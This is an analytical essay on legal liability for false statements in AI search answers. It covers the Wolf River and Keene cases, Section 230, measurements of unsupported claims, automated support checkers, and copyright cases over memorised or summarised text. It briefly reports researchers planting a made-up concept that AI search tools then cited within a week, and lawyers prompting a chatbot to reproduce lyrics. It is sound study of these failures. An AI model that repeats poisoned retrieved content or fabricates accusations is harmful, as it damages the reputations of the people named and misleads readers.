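Unlike Mark Walters, who admitted that ChatGPT's fabrication had done him no harm, Wolf River can identify customers who left. On 3 March 2025 one customer cancelled a $39,680 contract and referred to lawsuits he had found on Google. Two days later another raised the same concern and then cancelled a $150,000 contract, although Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false. A non-profit organisation withdrew from solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000, and a potential customer turned down a $26,400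 proposal. Together these were worth about $390,000.

Wolf River is asking for far more than that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* reports that Wolf River served a letter with its complaint putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and that in June 2025 it estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. These figures will be much harder to prove, because every loss itemised in the complaint dates from March 2025 and overviews vary with the query and the day. Wolf River will need evidence of what Google displayed in 2024 and of how many cancellations had other causes.

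Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs that blog, still considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier American AI libel claims, because of these losses and because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and so would probably not have to prove actual malice.

The only ruling so far concerns which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court, and Google had the right to move the case to federal court because the companies come from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake. The complaint asked only for more than $50,000 on each defamation claim, so Google had 30 days to move the case after receiving another document that made the higher stakes clear. Google moved it on 9 June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the 30 days had begun on 14 March with the letter about $24.7 million, which meant Google had acted too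 late, and he sent the case back to the state court.

Section 230 also applies in state courts, so Google has not lost the defence. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Google said publicly that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. PPC Land reports that on 11 November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the claim about a lawsuit.

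### A defence Google has not tested

Wolf River's complaint anticipates a Section 230 defence. It alleges that Google did more than archive or provide access to other people's content, and that it acted as an information content provider when it created the false statements and cited sources that did not support them. Neither Judge Bryan's ruling, as Volokh reprints it, nor the press coverage shows Google relying on Section 230. Google may still do so, since defendants usually list every available defence early and argue the promising ones later.

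Google may have good reasons to wait before raising a Section 230 defence. It would have to argue that someone else provided the accusation, and Wolf River could ask who did. Wolf River alleges that no cited page contains the accusation, and a judge would have to accept that allegation as true on a motion to dismiss. If Google lost, other plaintiffs would cite the ruling in cases about other overviews.

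In *Defamation by chatbot*, a February column for the *Daily Journal*, Baughman (2026) wrote that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. She is not a neutral observer, because she argued Robby Starbuck's case against Google in Delaware, as Adams records in her opinion. In March, the judge in *Bouck*, the case about Meta's advertisements, did not extend it either, according to the law firm Finnegan.

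Google's reported arguments in *Keene v. Google*, another American case about AI Overviews, were about what readers would believe. James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs. While in prison, he informed on Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), people who searched for Keene's net worth in 2025 found overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The overviews linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

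In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let most of Keene's claim go ahead. Google argued that a disclaimer accompanies every overview, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed none, and Durkin left that dispute for later. Like the Munich court, he was not persuaded by Google's argument that readers could check the link. He reasoned that many ordinary users would not read the Wikipedia article unless they had some reason for doubt, and that a citation makes further research look unnecessary. He distinguished *Walters* because someone who searches Google for a person's net worth wants facts, while the editor in *Walters* had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had seen several signs that it was unreliable.

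This reasoning concerns what the overview means, so another judge could accept all of it and still hold Google immune under Section 230. But it makes the citation count against Google on the question of meaning, even though the same citation is Google's best evidence under Section 230 that the information came from someone else.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), published on a little-known site, adds that Keene filed a new complaint in October. He alleges that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, about a year after Google apologised to him privately.

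### Quotation and paraphrase

A judge who reaches Section 230 could decide immunity separately for different sentences in an overview, since they can come from different places. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit divided one website into parts and gave immunity only to some of them.

A direct quotation would be the easiest output for Google to defend. The customer on Angie's List wrote that Wolf River had "damaged our newly installed roof". If an overview printed those words in quotation marks and named the review, it would work like an ordinary search snippet, which Section 230 covers. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), computer scientists Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto and law professor Mark Lemley consider such designs and argue that whether a system is immune depends on its technical details. A system that can only quote has a better claim to immunity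 than one that retrieves pages and then writes its own text about them.

Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the system puts it in the wrong place. One overview had the heading "Key points about the lawsuit against Wolf River Electric". If Google had put accurate quotations from the attorney general's announcement about other companies below it, every quoted word would have been someone else's, but the heading would have made them appear to be about Wolf River. Google would probably keep its immunity for the quotations and lose it for the heading. A system that couldn't write headings could still pick a passage about the wrong company, but the case would then look much more like the one Colin O'Kroley lost over a snippet.

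Section 230 is harder to apply to paraphrase. Another overview mentioned complaints about property damage, "like roof damage during installation". The Angie's List review supports this, although it is only one review and the overview referred to multiple complaints. If the reviewer was wrong about the roof, Section 230 could decide the case, because under ordinary defamation law someone who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it.

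Google's argument for immunity is that the accusation came from the reviewer and the rewording did not change it. The statute covers services that "digest" content, so it would be odd if a service lost its protection by digesting accurately. *Marshall's Locksmith* also supports Google, because the map pins in that case presented a scammer's information in a new form. Jess Miers, now a law professor, went further in a 2023 Techdirt article, arguing that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output depends entirely on third-party input. She compared it to search snippets and autocomplete.

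The best argument against immunity comes from the words "creation or development" in the statute's definition of a content provider. The material contribution test interprets only "development". A plaintiff can argue that Google's model *created* the sentence, since no one had written it before, so the court doesn't need to ask whether Google also developed it. Baughman similarly writes that the value of generative AI lies in fresh content.

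But this reading would also have denied immunity in *Marshall's Locksmith*, where the search engines created the map pins, and in *Kimzey*, where Yelp calculated the average rating. The courts granted immunity in both cases because they looked at where the harmful information came from, not who had produced its final form. If judges follow these decisions, Google should have immunity for an accurate paraphrase, particularly one that tells readers who made the accusation. Because the wording is new, a judge has reason to check more carefully that nothing has been added.

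More cases of this kind are likely. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes two claims in which the plaintiffs allege that an AI mischaracterised something rather than inventing it. By Volokh's count, they are the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts.

### Merged facts and inventions

The overview's main accusation against Wolf River probably combined two true facts. The attorney general had sued solar companies for deceptive sales practices, and Wolf River is a solar company in the same state. The complaint calls the accusation a fabrication, but many of the accusation's details, such as the exaggerated savings, resemble the attorney general's allegations against the actual defendants.

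The life sentence attributed to Keene looks like the same kind of error, since Hall received one. Another example comes from Canada, where a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025 after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently because it confused him with another man of the same surname. He has since sued Google. Canada has no equivalent of Section 230, so if a court rules on his case, it will probably do so directly under defamation law.

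In the United States, Google could argue that third parties supplied every fact in the Wolf River sentence and that its software treats all companies alike. It could also argue that the *Star Tribune* article had already put Wolf River next to the attorney general's lawsuit, just as the source in *O'Kroley* already contained the misleading ellipsis.

That argument would fail if Wolf River is right about the article. A newspaper can discuss an installer and a lawsuit against lenders in the same story without suggesting that the installer is a defendant. The overview added that suggestion, which is the defamatory part. Under the material contribution test, Google would then be like an editor who deletes the word "not" from a sentence, even though it added no new fact. After *Marshall's Locksmith*, Google cannot rely only on its software being neutral.

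An invented detail has no such facts behind it. If an overview of Wolf River's lawsuit included a judge and a trial date that don't appear on any web page, Google could rely only on the broadest version of Miers's argument. Under that version, an operator could hardly ever be a content provider. Chief Judge Garland's remarks about made-up addresses count against that theory.

A real sentence may contain several of these elements at once. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the overviews in Keene's new complaint described him as sentenced to ten years for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The ten years and the drug conspiracy match the court's account of his past. Keene says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons crime. If no source mentions weapons either, Google added only the word "weapons", and that word may be the whole basis of the claim.

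### How far the opponents of immunity agree

Many prominent commentators reject immunity for generative AI, but they do not all reject the same thing. Two of them, Senator Ron Wyden and the former congressman Chris Cox, wrote Section 230. In March 2023 they told the *Washington Post* that it should not protect tools like ChatGPT, because it covers other people's speech and not what a company creates itself. Courts interpret the words Congress passed, and they give little weight to comments the authors make 27 years later. Wyden and Cox were also talking about chatbots in general, before Google had put generated summaries above its search results for the general public.

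Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark a month earlier is closer to the problem of retrieval. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, he suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics produces content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside Section 230's protection. Plaintiffs often cite this, but he was exploring an assumption, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Google could also use the remark in its defence, because summarising four web pages sounds much more like digesting content than writing a poem does, at least when the summary is accurate.

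Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, take the broader position that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* In February 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which usually defends a broad Section 230, distinguished between aggregating other people's material and fabricating something new. This distinction fits the older cases better than Volokh and Bambauer's position does.

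Baughman also defends the broad position, but her best argument supports a narrower one. She expects operators to argue that their systems merely "remix" existing information, and replies that this defense should fail where a plaintiff can prove that the false claim never existed before the chatbot published it. Her reply is convincing for Wolf River's lawsuit, but it does not apply when an overview accurately repeats a false review.

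Baughman adds that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue, because no human made the statement. The Munich court relied on the same gap, but it exists only when an overview merges sources or invents a claim. When an overview paraphrases a review, the injured company can at least try to sue the reviewer, which is how Congress chose to handle online speech in general. Baughman's argument about subsection (c)(2), Section 230's separate protection for good-faith filtering, is stronger. She argues that it assumes a service is moderating someone else's content, and in any case Wolf River is complaining about text that Google displayed, not text it blocked.

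It may also become difficult to prove that a claim did not exist before an overview made it. In February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River alleges that people like this user had relied on Google, which would make the post a product of the false overviews. The thread then appeared in Google's search results. A later overview could retrieve the thread and cite it accurately, which would give Google an apparently independent source for its own mistake. The post also seems to conflict with the complaint's assertion that the defamatory statements appear only on Google's platform.

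A court could deal with this by looking at dates. Google cannot have taken its September 2024 claim from a post written the following February. But if a 2026 overview paraphrased the Reddit post, the operator could argue from the literal wording of Section 230 that another content provider supplied the information. It would be strange for an operator to gain immunity because people had believed its earlier errors. Judges could avoid that result by refusing to treat a person who merely repeats the operator's statement as the source of that statement, but it may be impossible to establish why an anonymous user wrote something.

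### Bills that would remove the protection

Congress could settle the matter by excluding AI from Section 230, but Baughman noted in February 2026 that no federal legislation had yet emerged. The most direct attempt was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June 2023. It would have removed a service's immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved using or providing generative AI. The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text" or other media from prompts or data that a person provides. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December, and it expired when that Congress ended.

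This definition depends on what a system *can* do. Google's summariser can write new text, so Google would have lost its immunity for everything in an AI Overview, even a word-for-word quotation from Angie's List for which it would have kept immunity in the ordinary search results below. The bill would have ended the argument over paraphrase, but operators would have gained no legal protection by keeping their systems close to the sources.

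The Sunset Section 230 Act, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025, would go further and repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. It needs no definition of AI, because the repeal would apply equally to generated summaries, search snippets and users' posts. Under either bill, Wolf River would still have to prove its defamation claim.

A narrower bill could base the exception on the statement instead of the system. It might remove immunity only for a statement that does not appear in material someone else provided, with the burden on the operator to identify that material. Courts would then have to compare each disputed sentence with its sources, which takes more work than deciding whether a product uses generative AI. Under such a rule, Wolf River could pursue Google over the statement about the attorney general's lawsuit but not the one about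 the customer's roof.

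## How often answers with sources go beyond them

Lawsuits involve only a few statements, all chosen because they hurt someone. To measure how often AI answers contain unsupported statements, researchers have to compare ordinary answers with the pages they cite.

Three studies did this for Google's AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used searches trending in the United States. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions that OpenAI had published for testing chatbots. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi carried out for the *New York Times*, using difficult factual questions with known answers. In a fourth study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged chatbots' answers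 about the news.

| Study | Answers tested | Judge | What counted as support | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7,491 AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model | Any page cited in the overview supports the claim, if only in broader terms | 11.0% of 98,020 claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 AI Overviews, September 2026 | HallOumi, a model trained to check claims | The pages cited for that statement support at least half of its factual sentences | 52.9% of 12,175 statements, or 43.3% after correcting for HallOumi's errors |
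| Webb | 1,609 AI Overviews, early 2026 | HallOumi++, a later version | The passages that Google's citation links point to support the claim | 33% of 4,876 claims |
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | Journalists | The sources given support the answer's claims | 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem |

### Why the rates differ so much

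The first three studies tested the same product in the same year, but their failure rates range from 11 to 53 percent. Different definitions of failure probably explain much of this range. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to the particular statement. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlight, so a claim supported further down the same page would fail.

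Support rates for health answers differ widely between studies. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for 56.7 percent of statements, even after correction. Xu and colleagues examined only 74 overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues used longer questions, averaging 44 words. But question length cannot explain much of the difference, because the uncorrected support rate rose only from 47.1 to 49.9 percent when Agnoli and colleagues kept just the shorter questions.

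The definition a court should prefer depends on the argument before it. Under Section 230, the operator has to show that someone else provided the statement. Support on any cited page should help with that, so the 11 percent figure is the closest measure. Judge Durkin's reasoning in *Keene* was about readers who trust a link without opening it. The higher figures matter more for that argument, because a reader who does open the link sees only that page.

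Even the lowest rate affects most answers. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, and 58 percent of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had at least one claim that failed. Many of these claims were trivial, such as one that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. Nobody counted how many of the claims could damage a person's reputation, so 11 percent is not a rate of defamation.

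The 11 percent figure may also overstate the rate of unsupported claims. It consists of claims that no cited page addressed (7.0 percent), claims that a cited page contradicted (2.7 percent) and claims on which the cited pages disagreed (1.4 percent). For attribution, the last group hardly counts as unsupported, since at least one cited page made the claim. The software also could not read social media posts or videos. If those had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3 percent.

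The broadcasters' figure is less precise for this purpose because it includes answers that gave no sources. It also combines products with very different results. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each. The ratings call for some caution because the journalists were judging how competitors for their audience used their employers' work, but they also knew the stories better than any software did.

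### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check whether citations supported the answers of four early AI search engines. Only 51.5 percent of the sentences were fully supported. A Stanford study of commercial legal research tools, first released in 2024, found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers, including cases where a tool cited a real source for a claim the source does not support.

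The 51.5 percent figure and the 89 percent that Xu and colleagues found are based on different questions, units and definitions, so the difference between them doesn't show progress. Comparisons that kept the method fixed had mixed results. When the BBC repeated its test of the four chatbots, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. Oumi put the same 158 questions to AI Overviews before and after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. The sample is small, and Oumi sells tools for this kind of checking. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

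The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tests models without retrieval by giving each one an article to summarise. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the latest models from four big developers, including Google and OpenAI, added unsupported material to between 6.5 and 19.2 percent of their summaries. The rate for GPT-4.1, which is a year and a half old, was 5.6 percent. Models have become far more capable in that time, but not reliably more faithful to the text they are given.

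Research agents, which read many pages and write long reports, also vary in citation accuracy. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test with 100 research tasks, it ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with web search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On DRACO, a 2026 test built from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality.

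### How an answer departs from its sources

The invented sentence about the Alder Street Bakery merges two bakeries, one that passed its inspection and another that the county closed. Giving the model documents does not fix this error and can even cause it, because a search for one name also returns pages about similar names.

An answer can also drop a qualifier, even when it draws on only one page. Suppose the local newspaper had written that a former employee accuses the bakery of selling week-old cakes, and the answer reads, "The Alder Street Bakery sells week-old cakes." Nearly every word comes from the newspaper, but the answer presents an accusation as fact. A lenient check may miss this kind of error. One real overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars, though the cited pages gave only the previous year's finishing time and the show's usual length. Xu and colleagues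 labelled that claim "vague" and counted it as supported.

Sometimes the cited page is on the right subject but does not contain the claim. In an example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a docter after a child had bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which they could not test: Google's system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that fit. If so, an operator would have trouble arguing that those pages provided the information.

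Finally, an answer can accurately repeat a page that is false. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. This can also happen without planted posts. EBU and BBC report that Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment to answer a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without mentioning that the segment was satire.

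Grounding, or tying an answer to retrieved documents, works best against errors like the one in *Walters*, where the model had no document and made one up. Merged entities, lost qualifiers and missing claims can all still occur with retrieval, but comparing the finished answer with its sources can catch them. If a retrieved page is itself false, this comparison won't catch the error, because the answer matches the page.

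### Supported and true are different things

About 91 percent of the overviews in Oumi's main sample answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between how accurate and complete an overview was and how well its citations supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. This evidence is limited because 89 percent of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions, which citations cannot prevent.

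Assessing defamation risk requires measuring both how often statements are false and how often their sources fail to support them. A true statement is not defamatory, even if no source supports it. The operator is most exposed to liability when a statement is both false and unsupported, but the studies of AI Overviews do not measure how often this happens.

### How an automatic support check works

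A support check starts by splitting the answer into claims that each assert one thing. The bakery sentence becomes two claims: county inspectors closed the Alder Street Bakery in March, and they found rodents at the Alder Street Bakery. Each claim has to repeat the full name, because the notice about Alder Avenue would seem to confirm a claim that said only "the bakery." When Xu and colleagues tested their splitting step by hand, only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, but the program had missed about 17 percent of the facts in the answers, and missed facts are never checked.

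The program then searches the cited pages for passages that could support each claim. HallOumi, for example, read long pages in overlapping pieces to avoid skipping any part. For each passage it estimated entailment, the probability that the claim is true if the passage is, and it accepted a sentence at 50 percent or more. The notice about Alder Avenue contains most of the words in both bakery claims, but it should score low for both because it concerns a different business.

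The studies end with that verdict, but an operator can then delete the claims that fail or have the model rewrite them from the passage, for example as "The Alder Street Bakery passed its March inspection, according to the local newspaper." The rewritten sentence needs checking too, since the model may again add something that isn't in the passage.

These programs make a lot of mistakes. On 29,320 claims that people had labelled, GauntletScore caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported claims and accepted 81.9 percent of the supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, but its overall accuracy is about the same as that of the best published checkers. On the part of the test that came from AI search engines, it caught only 69.2 percent of the unsupported claims. HallOumi, by contrast, was more likely to flag a supported statement than to miss an unsupported one. In a sample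 of 100 statements, it caught 30 of the 33 that people considered unsupported and wrongly flagged 16 of the 67 they considered supported.

Wrong citations are harder to catch when the cited page is on the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked language models whether the cited text supported the argument. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page number was wrong, they caught only 37 to 61 percent in court opinions, because they accepted text on the same general subject. GPT-4o caught the most of these, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct citations. The newest model tested was a few generations behind today's best, which may do better. The law firm's article in the Munich case was a similarly close mismatch, since it described the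 right sort of scam but the wrong company.

### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose an operator runs a checker with GauntletScore's average error rates on 1,000 claims from AI Overviews, and 11 percent of them are unsupported, as in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected. The checker catches 85 of the 110 unsupported claims and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 161 of the 890 supported claims. If the operator deletes everything the checker flags, 754 claims remain, of which 25, or 3.3 percent, are unsupported. This lowers the unsupported share considerably, but the operator deletes almost two supported claims for every unsupported one.

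The starting rate matters as much as the checker. If 433 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, which is the corrected rate for health questions, the same checker would miss 99 of them, and about 18 percent of the remaining claims would lack support.

The Munich court remarked that Google could compare an overview with its sources. Google can clearly do this after a complaint about one overview, because an employee can read a handful of pages and software error rates hardly matter. An operator could fairly object to an automated check on every answer before anyone sees it, since that would mean losing 161 good claims in 1,000. The objection would be weaker if the check covered only claims that accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing, because there are far fewer of those and the operator could show the reader the source's own words instead of deleting the claims that fail.

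## Copyright: the cost of staying close to the source

An operator that shows readers a source's exact words can argue more convincingly that the statement is someone else's, because it has added nothing. In a copyright case, the same argument works against the operator. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their expression, meaning their particular words and arrangement, but anyone may use the facts. If readers can recognise a newspaper's sentences in an AI answer, the newspaper may have a claim.

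### Why the usual American protections do not help

Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". An operator that quotes a newspaper article about the Alder Street Bakery could therefore be immune from the bakery's defamation claim but still have to defend the newspaper's copyright claim over the same sentence. American courts disagree about whether this exception also covers rights created by state law, such as a person's right to control commercial use of their name, but this does not affect copyright, which is federal law.

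Copyright law has its own safe harbour, which Congress added in 1998. It protects a service that stores material "at the direction of a user" and removes infringing material once it receives a notice. This works for a video site whose users upload films. It fits a generated answer poorly, because the user only asked a question and the operator's own system produced the disputed text. Removal also achieves less, since the model can write the same passage for another user. Another part of the safe harbour covers links to infringing pages, which might protect the citation beside an answer but not the answer itself.

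### Song lyrics from model memory

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 it won most of its case before the Munich court that later ruled on AI Overviews. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of a song by its title, and then for the refrain or a particular verse. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the lyrics came from what the model had memorized.

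A model can memorise a text that appears in the same form on many websites, because each next word becomes highly predictable. ChatGPT's versions differed somewhat from the originals, but the court considered them close enough to prove memorisation. It held that both the copy inside the model and the output infringed copyright.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because their prompts had produced them. The court held that the operators were responsible because they had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the models determined what the answers contained. The court said that control can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output, but that entering a simple prompt does not count as provocation.

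This seems right for someone who types only a song title. A user who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest contributes much more. The part of GEMA's evidence least typical of normal use came from customised versions of ChatGPT, which its lawyers had instructed to act as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full. But those instructions contained none of the lyrics, and the lawyers had also used the ordinary chatbot.

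GEMA's copyright claim was based on the fact that Grönemeyer and the other songwriters had written the lyrics. In a defamation case under Section 230, OpenAI could have used the same fact to argue persuasively that someone else had provided the words. GEMA also argued that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, but the court rejected that argument.

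The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, in original or altered form, and to pay damages still to be determined. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

### Summaries that replace the article

A retrieval system can copy an article when fetching it, and again when writing an answer too close to the original. In February 2025, 14 news and magazine publishers, including *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and Condé Nast, sued the Canadian company Cohere over both kinds of copying by its Command models. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon in New York to dismiss parts of the case. According to the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, Cohere did not challenge the claims about training and real-time retrieval.

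Cohere did challenge the claim over "substitutive summaries", which are detailed enough to read instead of the article. It argued that Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). McMahon rejected the argument two days after the GEMA judgment, finding that the publishers had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles (Tobitt, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, 2025).

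McMahon did not decide whether the summaries were fair use, the American defence that weighs, among other things, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. She also let the publishers argue that Cohere was liable for infringement by its users. The publishers could not see what users had asked for, but *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that she found their allegations sufficient at this stage.

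The publishers also alleged that Command had displayed their trademarks with articles it had made up. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that these trademark claims survived as well. Section 230 is unlikely to block such claims, because trademark law is also intellectual property law. A publisher may therefore be able to sue over an unsupported statement that carries its name, even where a person accused in that statement would first have to overcome an immunity defence.

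The suits against Perplexity, an AI search company, concern similar summaries. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued in October 2024 and quoted Perplexity's invitation to users to "skip the links". In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss that case or move it elsewhere, but she ruled only on which court should hear it, not on the summaries. *The New York Times* sued Perplexity that December.

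A ruling on fair use may come sooner in the news publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, which cover 10.8 million works. In October 2026 the publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

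In their filings, the defendants reported 24 instances of word-for-word reproduction in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case*). The publishers countered that AI crawlers visit their sites about 1,500 times for every reader they send back. OpenAI's figure suggests that long verbatim copying is rare in ordinary use, but it does not measure close paraphrase, the conduct Cohere has to defend.

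### Like Company: a summary too inaccurate to infringe

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice arose from a July 2023 article on a Hungarian news site run by Like Company. The article reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's Gemini to summarise it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the summary, which mentioned a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and critics who worried for the dolphins and the environment. Neither was in the article. Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875.

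Like Company relied on an EU right related to copyright, not on copyright itself. This right lets press publishers control online use of their publications, except for links and very short extracts. A Budapest court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which heard it in March 2026. On 3 November an adviser to the court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, published his opinion. The judges do not have to follow it and have not yet ruled.

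In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) recommends that the Court of Justice of the European Union decide only whether the chatbot's answers infringe copyright and leave aside the questions about training. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises two ways he proposes a chatbot could infringe. It could access an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or its answer could reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the article. An answer that only reports the article's facts would be lawful if the chatbot had lawful access.

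Rewording alone would not make an answer safe, but Szpunar did not think the dolphin summary met his test. Gemini's invented details probably helped Google, because a reader who wanted to know what Kozsó had planned still needed the article. If Gemini had invented an accusation against Kozsó instead of a pool, the summary's lack of resemblance to the article would have weakened Google's defence to a defamation claim.

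Szpunar's test for responsibility resembles the Munich court's idea of control. A chatbot's provider would be responsible for infringing use of articles if that use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Since Gemini is built to fetch pages and answer from them, Google could not easily blame a user who asks for a summary.

Enrico Bonadio and Andrés Guadamuz take a narrower view of the publishers' right. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a paper based on research funded by Google, they argue that summaries which paraphrase within "very short extracts" fall outside it. Their argument is compatible with Szpunar's opinion for an answer of a sentence or two, but it offers little protection to an answer that follows an article from beginning to end.

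Szpunar's test may also be hard to apply. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), a publisher claiming that a chatbot made its article available to the public would have to show that the article's expression is *systematically* recognisable in answers to related questions. One screenshot would hardly be enough, and only the operator has the full record of answers.

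### Filters that block long matches

Operators try to prevent copying with filters that look for long runs of words shared with protected texts. An operator can cut those texts into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and store a short numerical fingerprint of each run. As the model writes, the filter fingerprints the model's latest ten words. If the fingerprint matches a stored one, the filter can make the model choose a different word or stop the answer. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that compares stretches of about 150 characters with public code. Filtering is easier for a retrieval system than for a chatbot without retrieval, because the retrieval system has a record of the pages it just fetched.

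A filter that looks only for exact matches can miss copies with small changes. If a model replaces every tenth word of an article, no run of ten words matches, although 90 percent of the text is the same. In 2022 the computer scientist Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked all verbatim copying of training data and found that the model still produced near-copies, in some cases without any change to the prompt. An exact filter alone would not reliably keep OpenAI in compliance with the GEMA order, because the order covers altered versions of the lyrics.

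A looser filter that compares meanings instead of words would block lawful statements of fact along with close paraphrases, because two newspapers' independent reports of the same bakery inspection will have similar meanings. An exact filter set to catch very short runs of words blocks brief quotations and pushes the model towards paraphrase. A model that rewords a careful sentence to avoid a match may drop the qualifier that made it accurate.

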